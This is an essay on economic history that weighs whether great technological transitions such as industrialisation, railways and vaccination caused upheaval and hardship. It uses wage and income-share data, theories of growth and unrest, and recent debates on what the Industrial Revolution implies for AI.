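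The losses also fell very unevenly. The 1933 act paid landowners to plant less, and many in the South responded by evicting the sharecroppers who worked their fields. The number of Black farmers fell by 98%, from about 926,000 in 1920 to about 18,000 in 1997, while the total number of farms fell by about 70%. Discrimination by lenders and officials, including those of the Department of Agriculture, widened the gap. American farming is strong evidence against the claim that great change needs a catastrophe or leads to one, but much weaker evidence that such change can happen without suffering.

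### The poverty that came before

Optimists say that critics wrongly compare industrial life with modern comfort instead of with the life people left behind. *Life in The Grim Old Days* (Zubrin, 2026) reviews a book on this theme by Chelsea Follett, who has worked on the Cato Institute's Human Progress project. Her history stresses how wretched life was before the Industrial Revolution, though Zubrin notes that people began to escape those conditions long before the steam engine.

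Most numerical estimates support the bleak picture. In *Inequality among World Citizens* (2002), François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson estimated that the share of the world's people living in extreme poverty fell from 84% in 1820 to 24% in 1992, using a standard close to a dollar a day in 1985 prices. The estimates for 1820 are based on sparse records. Because the population grew so much, the number of extremely poor people rose over the same period, from about 0.9 billion to 1.3 billion, and fell sharply only later.

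England's population roughly doubled between 1760 and 1830, which in a farming economy would normally have pushed incomes down. The economic historian Joel Mokyr estimated that without the Industrial Revolution, British income per head could have been a fifth lower in 1830 than in 1760. If so, stagnant wages were better than the likely alternative. But nobody can observe that alternative, and the estimate assumes the population would have grown anyway. If industrial jobs encouraged earlier marriage and larger families, industry caused some of the downward pressure on incomes that it offset.

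### The case that machines get too much blame

Two recent essays apply these arguments to fears about AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that lobbies for faster innovation and is partly funded by technology companies, published *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* in December 2025. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, appeals more broadly to history, arguing that technology makes lives better. The Cato Institute, which published Schlott's essay in November 2026, is a libertarian think tank that favours free markets and light regulation and is funded by private donors. Both organisations have a stake in the conclusion, but their arguments should be judged on the evidence.

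ITIF reasonably blames part of the hardship of early nineteenth-century Britain on war debts and bad harvests. Britain came out of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 owing around twice its annual output, and paid the interest largely through taxes on everyday goods such as beer, sugar and tea, which fell hardest on the poor. The Corn Laws, tariffs that a Parliament of landowners imposed on foreign grain, kept bread expensive until 1846. Spinning machines caused none of this. But taxes and harvests affected every trade, so they cannot explain why the pay of hand-loom weavers collapsed while that of many other workers did not.

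ITIF also argues that productivity grew too slowly from 1770 to 1830, by its estimate less than 0.4% a year, for employers to have kept large gains for themselves. This fits Crafts's findings on steam. But growth of 0.4% a year would add up to 27% over sixty years, so there were some gains to share, though not large ones.

Its evidence on wages is weaker. It quotes Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson's 1983 article in the Economic History Review, which found large material gains after 1820. Later research has produced less optimistic estimates, and 1820 is some sixty years into the Industrial Revolution. A second study found that the labour share changed little between 1820 and 1870, which leaves the earlier decades untested. ITIF suggests that readers should distrust the idea of Engels' pause because of Engels's politics, but Allen coined the term and based it on modern wage and output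 data.

### Who gets the benefit of an invention

ITIF's best argument is that competition passes the savings from new technology on to customers. A mill owner who installs a better machine makes extra profit only until rivals install it too and they all start undercutting one another. The effect can be large. A pound of fine cotton yarn sold for 38 shillings in 1786 and for less than 7 shillings in 1807.

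William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, studied how much of an innovation's value goes to its inventors and their investors in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). He measured how far profits above the normal return on investment rose when productivity did. For American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001, he estimated that innovators initially kept about 7% of an innovation's value, and that these extra profits then shrank by about 20% a year as rivals caught up. By his estimate, innovators kept about 2.2% of the value over an innovation's whole life.

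Official statistics can miss part of what customers gain. In a separate study, Nordhaus calculated that an ordinary worker in 1800 had to work more than five hours to buy the candles for 1,000 lumen-hours of light, roughly what a 75-watt bulb gives off in an hour. In 1992 the same amount of light took about half a second of work. Price indexes had recorded only a small part of that improvement.

The 2.2% kept by innovators is an average for one country and period, and a firm with a strong patent or a near-monopoly can keep much more. The figure also doesn't show how the remaining 97.8% was divided among everyone else. Suppose a machine makes goods cheaper by $300 a year for every household but cuts one weaver's annual pay by $12,000. The weaver also saves $300 but is still $11,700 a year worse off. Cheaper cloth also helped poor families in 1810 less than the fall in price suggests, because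 they spent most of their money on food and British mills exported much of their output.

### Ruin that the averages hide

A small group can lose almost everything without any visible effect on national figures. If a trade with 1% of a country's workers and income loses half its pay, average income falls by 0.5%, and a year of ordinary growth makes up the loss. Even cautious optimists accept that such losses were real. On the London School of Economics' Business Review blog, Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth report little evidence that the Industrial Revolution caused widespread long-term unemployment. People at the time complained more about long hours and child labour in the fast-growing factories. But the three also report that, by many estimates, labourers' wages took more than a working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

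That is a serious problem for the argument that everything turned out well in the end. A worker who was 20 in 1790 was 70 in 1840, if still alive. Higher wages in the 1870s helped that worker's grandchildren but came too late for the worker. Economists often approve a change if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Early industrial Britain might have met that standard, but the winners mostly did not compensate the losers. Mokyr and his co-authors point out that modern governments can do so through public services and income transfers. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that shared gains have depended on technologies that create new work and on workers strong enough to claim a share.

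### Vaccines and clean water

Medicine and sanitation offer much better examples of large gains with little harm. The United States licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine in 1955, and reported cases fell from about 29,000 that year to fewer than 6,000 in 1957. Smallpox was still killing about 2 million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against the disease. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and the campaign had cost about $300 million. Both vaccines protected the people who received them, so the gains did not take generations to arrive.

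Clean water sometimes worked almost as quickly. When cholera returned to London in 1866, it killed more than 5,000 people, most of them in the part of the East End not yet connected to the city's new sewers. Economists disagree about how much sanitation reduced deaths overall. David Cutler and Grant Miller (2005) credited filtered and chlorinated water with nearly half of the fall in death rates in large American cities in the early twentieth century. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees (2022) re-examined the question with more cities and found no substantial effect on total mortality.

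Vaccination also brought some serious harms. In 1955 one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, sold polio vaccine that contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed 10. In Rio de Janeiro in 1904, a law making smallpox vaccination compulsory set off riots in which about 30 people died. The city government had also been demolishing poor people's homes in the name of public health. These harms resulted from failures of manufacture or government, and people could have been protected from disease without them.

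Vaccines and sewers did so little economic damage partly because few people earned a living from disease, whereas the power loom took over work that supported hundreds of thousands of weavers. Better health also did not always raise incomes. In *Disease and Development* (2007), Acemoglu and Johnson found that new drugs and public-health campaigns greatly lengthened lives in poor countries from the 1940s but did not raise income per head, because the population grew too.

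## The view that fast growth causes its own upheaval

Unlike vaccines, most inventions that raise output take customers, jobs or status away from someone. Several writers have therefore concluded that fast growth causes upheaval even when no war or plague comes first. Joseph Schumpeter described how growth ruins firms, and Mancur Olson described how it unsettles whole societies. Simon Szreter argued that it kills people when governments fail to respond, and Carlota Perez argued that it goes through a financial crash.

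### Schumpeter's creative destruction

Schumpeter, an Austrian economist, popularised the phrase "creative destruction" in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). In his account, an entrepreneur borrows money to try something new, such as a product, a method or a way of organising a business. If it works, the firm earns high profits until imitators arrive, compete for workers and materials, and drive down prices. Older firms then face both higher costs and lower prices. Their machines and their staff's skills lose value, and many of these firms close even if their managers have made no mistakes.

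Schumpeter thought this kind of competition mattered far more than price cuts among similar firms. A stagecoach company could survive a rival coach that charged a penny less, but not competition from a railway. He also thought the losses helped raise living standards, because failing firms release workers and capital that new firms can use.

Creative destruction goes on all the time, mostly without upheaval. Steven Davis, John Haltiwanger and Scott Schuh calculated in *Job Creation and Destruction* (1996) that American factories eliminated about one in ten manufacturing jobs in an average year between 1973 and 1988, while new and growing factories added almost as many. The United States had recessions in those years but no breakdown of order. Schumpeter's theory explains why growth produces losers, but whether there are enough of them to cause upheaval depends on how many firms fail at once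 and whether other employers are hiring. Schumpeter thought that innovations come in clusters, which he blamed for the booms and slumps of the business cycle.

### Olson on rapid growth

In *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963), Olson argued that rapid growth can cause upheaval. He was responding to American officials and scholars who believed that economic development would keep poor countries stable and prevent communists from taking power. In his 1982 book, he argued that upheaval can also clear the way for growth.

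Growth changes who has money faster than it changes who has respect or power. A merchant's son may become richer than the landowner whose family still runs the district. The landowner resents falling behind, and the merchant's son resents having no say. Both have also drifted away from the castes, guilds and extended families that used to give people their place. The American Interest's *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006), an essay about Olson's article, stresses that people on the way up can be as disruptive as people on the way down. Growth also draws people into cities, where agitators can reach them easily.

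Olson also argued that rapid growth can make most people poorer for a time. A country that builds many factories has to set aside output that its people would otherwise have consumed. Fast growth often brings inflation, and wages tend to lag behind prices, although some economists at the time disputed that. The gains may also go to a minority. Suppose 100 families each earn $1,000 a year, and growth raises the incomes of 30 of them to $2,000 and cuts those of the other 70 to $800. Average income rises by 16%, while the typical family's income falls by 20%. Countries new to growth seldom have unemployment pay or other ways to help people who lose out.

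Olson thought it would be "absurd" to explain political instability by growth alone. He expected the theory to fit poor countries, whose institutions had rarely had to adapt, much better than rich ones, and to fit the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand least of all.

His examples included Russia, Cuba and Czechoslovakia, but none is strong evidence. Russian industry grew quickly before 1914, but the revolutions of 1917 came after more than two years of war with Germany and severe food shortages in the cities. The Czechoslovak Communists won 38% of the vote in the free election of 1946, just after a German occupation that the Soviet army did most to end. Cuba was rich by Latin American standards, but Marianne Ward and John Devereux (2012) estimated that its incomes were closer to American and European levels in the 1920s than in the 1950s, so its growth before the revolution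 of 1959 was not especially fast.

West Germany and Japan grew very fast after 1945 and remained stable. The American Interest attributes this to clear rules, which the Allies largely imposed, but still considers Olson "at least half right". Its better example for Olson is pre-1914 Germany, whose leaders wanted political influence to match the country's new economic strength. Even there, growth explains the ambition better than it explains the decision to go to war.

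### Does unrest follow growth or slumps?

If Olson is right, unrest should be more common after fast growth. The main rival view is that unrest follows falling incomes. Comparing growth rates with outbreaks of violence is not enough to show which view is right, because fighting damages economies and investors pull out of a country when they expect trouble.

Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, got around this problem by using rainfall, which conflict doesn't affect. They studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999, or 743 country-years. Most farmers there depended on rain, and in the median country only 1% of cropland was irrigated, so a dry year reduced national income. The researchers estimated how much changes in rainfall affected growth, then checked whether the growth due to rainfall predicted civil conflict. They counted a year as one of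 conflict if fighting between a government and an armed group killed at least 25 people.

When growth fell by five percentage points, the chance of conflict in the following year rose by more than 12 percentage points. There was conflict in 27% of country-years, so the risk rose by nearly half. Good years lowered the risk about as much as bad years raised it, which is the opposite of what Olson's theory suggests. Miguel and colleagues think that poor harvests make it easier for militias to recruit young men who have little other work. To their surprise, the effect was no smaller in richer or more democratic countries.

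The size of the effect is very uncertain. Rainfall predicted growth only weakly, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to about 24 percentage points. Antonio Ciccone disputed the method in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2011), a comment on the original study. Ordinary years tend to follow very wet ones, so a fall in rainfall may mean only that the year before was unusually wet. Ciccone argued that higher rainfall went with more conflict. Miguel and Satyanath replied in *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict* that he had used faulty code and outdated conflict data, and that his result did not hold up under simple checks.

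A larger body of work uses changes in world commodity prices, which most poor countries cannot influence. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, combined 46 natural experiments and found that price changes made no difference to conflict on average, but that higher prices for crops that need many workers reduced fighting, while higher oil prices increased it. Farm work gives potential recruits an income, whereas oil employs few people and gives armed groups something to fight over. Booms of the same size can therefore reduce or increase conflict, depending on who receives the money.

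Studies also link revolutions to slumps. Knutsen (2014), in *Income Growth and Revolutions*, used data on 150 countries from 1919 to 2003 and found that low short-term growth made both attempted and successful revolutions more likely. Knutsen also tested the "J-curve" theory of the sociologist James Davies, who argued in 1962 that revolutions come when a long rise in living standards ends in a sharp fall. Revolutions did happen more often after such a pattern, but this was largely because of the economic crisis itself, and the earlier rise added little.

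Ustyuzhanin (2024), in *Wealth and Rebellion*, examined revolutions that relied on unarmed protest, such as many of those in the Arab Spring. The study covers 1950 to 2019 and up to 10,183 country-years, and such revolutions began in only 1.3% to 2.5% of them. A country's growth over the previous five years made no statistically significant difference in any of the eight models, but its income level did. The risk was low in poor and rich countries and highest in middle-income ones, at very roughly $10,000 a head in 2017 dollars. Ustyuzhanin, Fain and Korotayev found the same curve in *Economic development and revolutions. A cross-national investigation* (2026). Korotayev, Vaskin and colleagues (2018), in *Economic Development and Sociopolitical Destabilization*, found a similar pattern for political instability more broadly, with the strongest link among poorer countries, as Olson had expected.

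This curve supports Olson's idea that a society is vulnerable while it is changing from poor to rich, but it doesn't show that faster growth makes a society more vulnerable. A country whose income per head grows 7% a year goes from $5,000 to $15,000 in about 16 years. At 2%, the same rise takes about 55 years. If countries are vulnerable because their incomes are middling, fast growth brings them into that income range sooner but also takes them out of it sooner.

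Survey evidence on attitudes to revolt fits the evidence on events. MacCulloch (2004), in *The Impact of Income on the Taste for Revolt*, used surveys of about a quarter of a million people and found that an extra $1,600 of GDP per head went with a fall of 2.4 percentage points, or 41%, in the share who supported revolt. *Economic growth and political survival*, which covers 160 countries from 1963 to 2001, finds that faster growth also makes leaders more likely to keep their jobs, in autocracies as well as democracies.

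Treisman, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, provides the best support for Olson. He found that rising income does make governments more democratic, but typically over 10 to 20 years, and mostly after the leader who was in power during the growth has fallen. Growth may therefore build up pressure for change that takes effect during a later slump or succession struggle. Olson said he was explaining the causes of instability, not the timing of revolutions, so tests that look only a few years ahead cannot refute him. They do count against the idea that a burst of growth is dangerous in itself.

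### Szreter's four Ds

Simon Szreter, a historian at Cambridge, is more concerned with health than with revolutions. In a 1997 article he described a sequence of four Ds: disruption, deprivation, disease and death. He argues in *Health, Economy, State and Society in Modern Britain* that growth always disrupts because it changes what people's land, skills and work are worth. In his view, politics determines whether deprivation, disease and death follow.

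Industrial Britain went through the whole sequence. In the disruption stage, people moved to the towns faster than officials could keep track of them. The Church of England's parish registers, which dated from 1538, broke down in most towns, partly because many of the newcomers were Catholics or Protestants outside the established church.

Deprivation followed because people unknown to officials had little claim to help. England had an unusually thorough system of poor relief, funded by local property taxes, but many migrants avoided the authorities for fear of being sent back to their home parishes. In 1834 Parliament also made relief much harsher and required people without work to enter workhouses. Spending on poor relief fell from about 2% of national income to about 1%.

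Disease spread because crowded towns needed sewers and clean water that voters would not pay for. Szreter, in *Health and Wealth*, blames this partly on a reform meant to make town government more democratic. From 1835, it gave the vote in town elections to small property owners, who also paid the local taxes and for a generation mostly rejected large projects. Cholera arrived, smallpox returned, and by the 1830s and 1840s death rates in most industrial towns were probably higher than at any time in the previous century.

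Government statisticians were publishing the death rates and calling many of the deaths preventable, so ignorance does not explain the delay. Parliament tried to push the towns to act with the Public Health Act of 1848, but most resisted. Heavy spending on sanitation began only in the 1870s, after a reform in 1869 gave many more working people a vote in town elections. Joseph Chamberlain, a wealthy manufacturer who became mayor of Birmingham, could then win elections by promising improvements that both large employers and their workers wanted.

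By the 1870s towns were also richer and engineers had more experience building sewers. But Toke Aidt, Martin Daunton and Jayasri Dutta found support for the political explanation in *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise in England and Wales* (2010). They compared towns in 1868, 1871 and 1886 and found a U-shaped relationship between the spread of the vote and spending on urban amenities. Spending was lower where the vote had spread only as far as the middle class, and higher where it had spread further.

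Szreter's sequence therefore does not show that suffering is inevitable. He treats the disruption as unavoidable, but a town could have stopped the sequence before it led to deaths by building sewers, and a government could have done so by keeping up poor relief. He credits the old poor relief system with making England the first country to escape famine deaths, by the seventeenth century, well before industrialisation. He names three things that turn growth into better health: official recognition of every person's right to security, organisations through which people can press their interests, and some form of social security.

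### Perez on booms and crashes

The economist Carlota Perez extended Schumpeter's idea of clusters in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s: the Industrial Revolution, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and mass production, and information technology. She treats each as a group of related inventions, so a single technology such as AI is part of the fifth.

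Perez argues that each revolution goes through a similar sequence. As older industries mature, investors there find fewer good opportunities and turn to new firms that are earning high profits. Their money pays for many experiments and for more infrastructure than anyone yet needs. Rising share prices draw in people who care only about selling at a higher price, and eventually the market crashes. The crash discredits the speculators, and public anger pushes governments to regulate finance and spread the benefits. Firms throughout the economy can then use the cheap infrastructure left by the boom, and a "golden age" begins. In an essay for Project Syndicate (2024), Perez gives the example of the mass-production revolution. Fascism and communism flourished in its troubled middle years, and the welfare state and the post-war boom came afterwards.

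The British railway boom of the 1840s fits most of this sequence. Railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two thirds of their value by 1850. Companies never built about a third of the track that Parliament had approved, but the network still grew from about 2,000 miles to about 6,000. Crafts estimates that steam engines and railways made their largest contribution to British growth in 1850–70. The politics fit less well. Parliament limited the working hours of women and young people in factories in 1847, but in the 1850s it made it easier for companies to raise money from investors, so the prosperity arrived without much new control of finance. Potato blight and bad harvests caused far more of the hardship of those years than the railways did, and grain imports also contributed to the financial crisis of 1847.

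The dot-com boom fits Perez's sequence less well. The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, but the American recession of 2001 was mild. Wray (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that the boom left behind a largely unused network that later carried social media. However, the surge in American productivity ended in the mid-2000s, about when a golden age would be expected under the sequence.

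Perez wrote in 2024 that the golden age was still within reach and that politics was holding it back. She may be right, but if we blame politics whenever a golden age fails to arrive, a missing golden age can never count against the theory. The gap between crash and prosperity has also varied widely, from a few years after the railway crash to more than fifteen after the crash of 1929, with a depression and a world war in between. More than twenty years after the crash of 2000, the golden age has still not arrived.

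How much a crash hurts people depends heavily on debt. In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied 17 countries over 140 years and found that bubbles did much more economic damage when borrowing had grown quickly alongside them. Dot-com investors mostly lost their own money, whereas the housing crash of 2007–08 brought down banks. Wray thinks the financing of the AI boom looks more like that of the housing bubble, and expects it to leave "waste and destruction" instead of useful infrastructure. Wray's forecast points to a weakness in Perez's sequence, which relies on the leftovers being useful. Computer chips become outdated within a few years, whereas railway embankments last for more than a century.

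### Manheim's five transformations

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, makes a more sweeping argument in *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a 2026 LessWrong post. He accepts that technology has made people better off in the long run, but argues that the largest technological changes harmed most of the people who lived through them, sometimes for many generations.

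He begins with farming, which he says worsened health for some ten thousand years, and the Industrial Revolution, which he says did harm for closer to a century. He then asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations, and it added writing, iron-working, and electricity, computing and telecommunications as a single group. When he first asked about their near-term effects, ChatGPT listed benefits. He then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had harmed most of the people it first affected, which he admits was a leading question, and ChatGPT made a case for all five. Writing, for instance, helped palaces and tax collectors long before it helped ordinary readers, and iron was used for weapons as well as ploughs.

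Manheim also names exceptions, including vaccines, sanitation and perhaps refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles. He suggests that inventions that help people directly do good from the start, while those that change production or coordination tend to strengthen people who already have power. This hypothesis is reasonable and fits the contrast between the polio vaccine and the power loom.

Some of the evidence is weaker. The post states that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840, but official returns for 1839 counted about 420,000 textile factory workers, roughly 2% of the population. A third is closer to the share of workers employed in all industry, many of whom worked at home or in small workshops. One commenter objected that electricity and telephones had spread smoothly and helped their users immediately, and Manheim agreed that electrification was arguable.

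Manheim gives 2:1 odds (about 67%) that people will widely agree there was a period when AI was clearly net negative. His forecast assumes that in 2040 AI far surpasses human abilities, and that transhumanists, who favour using technology to transform the human condition, agree that the future has turned out at least moderately well. He says he is not very confident, and notes that the bad period might last only weeks, or that AI might solve problems faster than it creates them. He adds that the sample is tiny, and that AI may have more in common with the emergence of a new species than with earlier technologies.

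Five cases are too few to produce a reliable rate. If four of the five transformations were harmful at first, the usual 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about 28% to more than 99%. That calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which they are not. Writing and iron-working both spread through farming societies, so three of the five cases include the same taxes and wars, suffered by the same peasants. The count also depends on how someone draws up the list. If electricity, telecommunications and computing were three separate cases, and all three were benign, four of seven transformations would have been harmful at first.

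The way the cases were chosen is a more serious problem than their number. People tend to remember a technology as transformative partly because it caused upheaval. Suppose 30 of 100 major inventions did harm at first and 70 did not. If half of the harmful ones but only a tenth of the others become famous as great transformations, the famous list has 15 harmful cases and 7 benign ones. Anyone working from that list would estimate the rate of harm at 68%, when the true rate is 30%.

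The forecast would also be fairly easy to satisfy, because it requires only "some period" of net harm. If each year of a ten-year transition had an independent 10% chance of being clearly bad, the chance of at least one bad year would be 65%. Manheim suggests that harmful phases are getting shorter, from ten thousand years to one hundred and then perhaps to something briefer, but only two observations support this.

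Optimists make the same mistake when they argue from vaccines and washing machines. Perez studies only five revolutions, and she dated their phases knowing how the first four had turned out. A fairer test would choose the technologies before looking at their effects. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 general-purpose technologies in *Economic Transformations* (2005), from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. A researcher could decide in advance what counts as harm and over how many years, then examine all 24. But little evidence survives about how the wheel or bronze affected ordinary people, and nanotechnology's main effects may still lie ahead. Studies of a single transition can draw on far more evidence, because historians can compare decades, trades and towns that changed at different speeds.

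## Wages and output in the Industrial Revolution

Economists have studied Britain's Industrial Revolution more closely than any other transition, and it is the usual precedent for fears that machines will enrich a country without enriching its workers. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, used it as a warning about AI in *The Technology Trap* (2019). His main figures came from *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), which found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

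Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists "grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners". The wage figures come from the economic historian Charles Feinstein, who divided manual workers' average earnings by an index of the cost of living.

To find out who received the rest of the gains, Allen split national income into wages, rents and profits. He multiplied the average wage by the number of workers and the average rent by the area of farmland, and counted the remainder as profit. On these estimates, labour's share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the mid-nineteenth, while the profit share rose from about 20% to more than 40%. The profit rate, or annual profit as a percentage of capital, rose from about 10% to more than 20%. Labour's share recovered by 1900.

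### Allen's model

The economist Arthur Lewis argued that factories in poor countries can hire surplus farm workers at a subsistence wage until the surplus runs out. This could explain a long stall in wages followed by growth, but Allen thinks it does not fit Britain. Only 36% of British workers were in farming in 1801, compared with 75–80% in the countries Lewis had in mind, and British wages were already among the highest in the world.

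Allen's own explanation is a shortage of capital. In the model, output (*Y*) depends on labour (*L*), capital (*K*) and land (*T*):

*Y* = *f*(*AL*, *K*, *T*)

*A* stands for technology, which makes each worker more productive. If a new machine lets one spinner do the work of two, the effect is the same as doubling the number of spinners. The extra effective labour needs buildings and equipment, so capital becomes scarcer and its owners earn more from it.

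Wages and output depended partly on how easily firms could use labour in place of capital. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which the ratio of capital to labour changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Allen puts it at only about 0.2 in 1810. It was low because every worker who moved to a town needed housing and streets, and most trades had little choice of equipment. Weavers, for example, used much the same looms in England, where wages were high, as in India, where they were low.

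Suppose wages are 60% of output, profits 20% and rents 20%, and new technology cuts capital per unit of effective labour by 10%. With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.2, profits rise by about half relative to wages. If rents stay at 20%, labour's share falls to about 53%. Output per worker would then have to rise by 13% to keep the average wage unchanged.

The second half of Allen's model explains why wages recovered. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen assumes that owners did all the saving. He estimates that they invested about 19.6% of profits and 13.8% of rents. At those rates, investment is about 6.7% of output if profits and rents each take 20%, and about 9.5% if profits take 40% and rents 12%. Higher profits paid for more factories, houses and railways. By the middle of the century capital was growing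 as fast as effective labour, and from then on wages rose with output.

Allen set the model's parameters to match the income shares of 1770 and 1860. The model reproduced the timing of the changes in between, including the doubling of the profit rate, and matched the decades up to 1913 fairly well. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, the model economy did not grow and inequality did not change. When he removed population growth, wages kept up with output almost from the start, because owners did not have to equip millions of additional workers. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly, so Allen concludes that population growth alone does not hold wages down.

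He also concludes that wages could not have kept pace with productivity, because owners needed the extra income to pay for the investment. If so, much of the workers' hardship was a necessary part of industrialising, and a fairer division of income could not have prevented it. This conclusion goes further than the model supports, because the model assumes that owners were the only possible source of savings. It leaves out alternatives such as public borrowing for housing and sewers, or lending from abroad.

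### Crafts's revision

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020, published in Oxford Economic Papers in 2022) disputes the facts that the model is meant to explain. Crafts used annual estimates of British output and prices that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015. He also corrected Allen's headline figures. Allen's sources imply that output per worker rose by 39% between 1780 and 1840, not 46%. The 12% rise in wages is Feinstein's figure, and Allen's preferred cost-of-living index gives 18%.

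In the newer data, output per worker rose 15.9% from 1770 to 1820, and real consumption earnings, the usual measure of real wages, rose 11.6%. The table shows these series and the division of income over time. "Product wages" are the same money wages adjusted for the price of what the country produced.

| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Consumption earnings (1770 = 100) | Product wages (1770 = 100) | Labour share | Rent share | Profit share |
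|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.0% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 55.8% | 18.3% | 25.9% |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 59.0% | 15.8% | 25.2% |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 59.2% | 12.5% | 28.3% |
| 1850 | 154.3 | 148.9 | 165.3 | 65.3% | 10.5% | 24.2% |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 | 60.2% | 8.5% | 31.3% |

Ending the comparison in 1820 overstates workers' progress. Over the next twenty years output per worker rose by 24% but consumption earnings by only 14%, and the gap did not close again until about 1850. Engels' pause still appears in the newer data, but it is shorter and milder.

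For Crafts, the main puzzle is why growth was so slow. He estimates that total factor productivity rose by about 0.4% a year between 1800 and 1830, compared with Allen's 0.7%. Textiles, metals and machine-making still employed only 13.4% of workers in 1851, and steam had little effect before 1830. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) use a different method, estimating English productivity from wages and population. They also find that it grew slowly, by 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800 and 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860.

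### The labour share and the choice of prices

If *w* is the average money wage, *L* the number of workers, *Y* the quantity of output and *p* its price, the formula for the labour share is

labour share = *wL* / *pY* = (*w*/*p*) / (*Y*/*L*)

The share therefore rises when wages, adjusted for the price of output, grow faster than output per worker. Crafts starts from a labour share of 55.8% in 1800, which is Allen's own figure, and calculates the share in any other year *t* as

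share in *t* = share in 1800 × (growth of *w*/*p* since 1800) ÷ (growth of *Y*/*L* since 1800)

where each growth term is the later value divided by the value in 1800. For 1840, product wages had grown by a factor of 139.8/104.2, or 1.342, and output per worker by a factor of 143.9/113.8, or 1.265. The labour share comes to 55.8% × 1.342 ÷ 1.265, or 59.2%.

Consumption earnings, which are adjusted for the cost of living instead, grew by a factor of only 1.163, so the formula gives a labour share of 51.3%. With the same money wages and output, the labour share therefore either rises by more than three percentage points or falls by more than four, depending on the price index. Allen used the cost of living because no annual index of output prices existed in 2009.

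The example of one weaver shows why output prices are the right ones for this purpose. Suppose the weaver makes 20 yards of cloth a week, which the mill sells for 20 shillings, and earns 12 shillings. Labour's share is 60%. A better loom then doubles output to 40 yards, but competition halves the price of cloth, so the mill still takes 20 shillings and pays the weaver 12. The weaver produces twice as much, but if the family spends its money on bread at an unchanged price, it eats no better. Labour's share is still 60%, and the gain has gone to people who buy cloth rather than to the mill owner.

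Many buyers of British goods were abroad. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of British exports fell by 44% relative to the price of imports. Wages could therefore lag behind output without employers taking a larger share of it.

### Did owners gain at workers' expense?

Crafts agrees with Allen that profits took a growing share of income, but finds the increase came out of landowners' share. Between 1770 and 1860 the profit share rose by 14 percentage points and the rent share fell by 13. He calls this a redistribution between "vieux riche and nouveau riche". In his figures, labour's share fell by about five points between 1770 and 1800, before the period Engels described, and had mostly recovered by 1820.

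Most other estimates are closer to Crafts's than to Allen's. In Allen's 2009 series, as Crafts tabulates it, labour's share falls from 55.8% in 1800 to 49.0% in 1840 and 44.4% in 1860. Allen later calculated labour's share from "social tables", in which people of the time had estimated each class's income, and got 56.6% for both 1798 and 1846. A standard estimate for 1856 is 57.8%.

In Allen's favour, he repeated his calculation using money values for both wages and national income, which avoids the problem of price indexes, and labour's share still fell, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. The remaining disagreement is therefore about how large national income was in those years, which nobody measured directly. Profits are calculated by subtracting wages and rents from national income, so errors in any of those figures carry over into profits.

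Investment rose from about 6% of output in 1760 to about 11% in the 1830s and 1840s, which is also hard to reconcile with Crafts's numbers. At the saving rates Allen estimated, Crafts's shares of profit and rent would have paid for investment of only about 7.3% of output in 1840. Either owners began to save a much larger part of their income, or profits were higher than Crafts estimated. Allen derived the saving rates from his own profit figures, however, which weakens this evidence.

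Economists still dispute whether owners gained at workers' expense. The evidence now leans against a large transfer from workers to owners after 1800, but a transfer of a few percentage points would be within the margin of error.

### Rival wage series

They also disagree about how much wages rose. The table gives four estimates of the rise in British or English real wages from 1780 to 1840.

| Series | Total rise | Average rise per year |
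|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | 0.2% |
| Feinstein's money wages with Allen's price index | 18% | 0.3% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | 0.5% |
| Clark | 46.5% | 0.6% |

All sides accept that wages grew slowly for about two generations. Even the highest estimate is less than half the 1.3% a year that Allen finds for 1840–1900. But if output per worker rose by 38% or 39%, the first two estimates in the table imply that wages clearly lagged behind it, Humphries and Weisdorf's implies that they almost kept pace, and Clark's implies that they grew faster.

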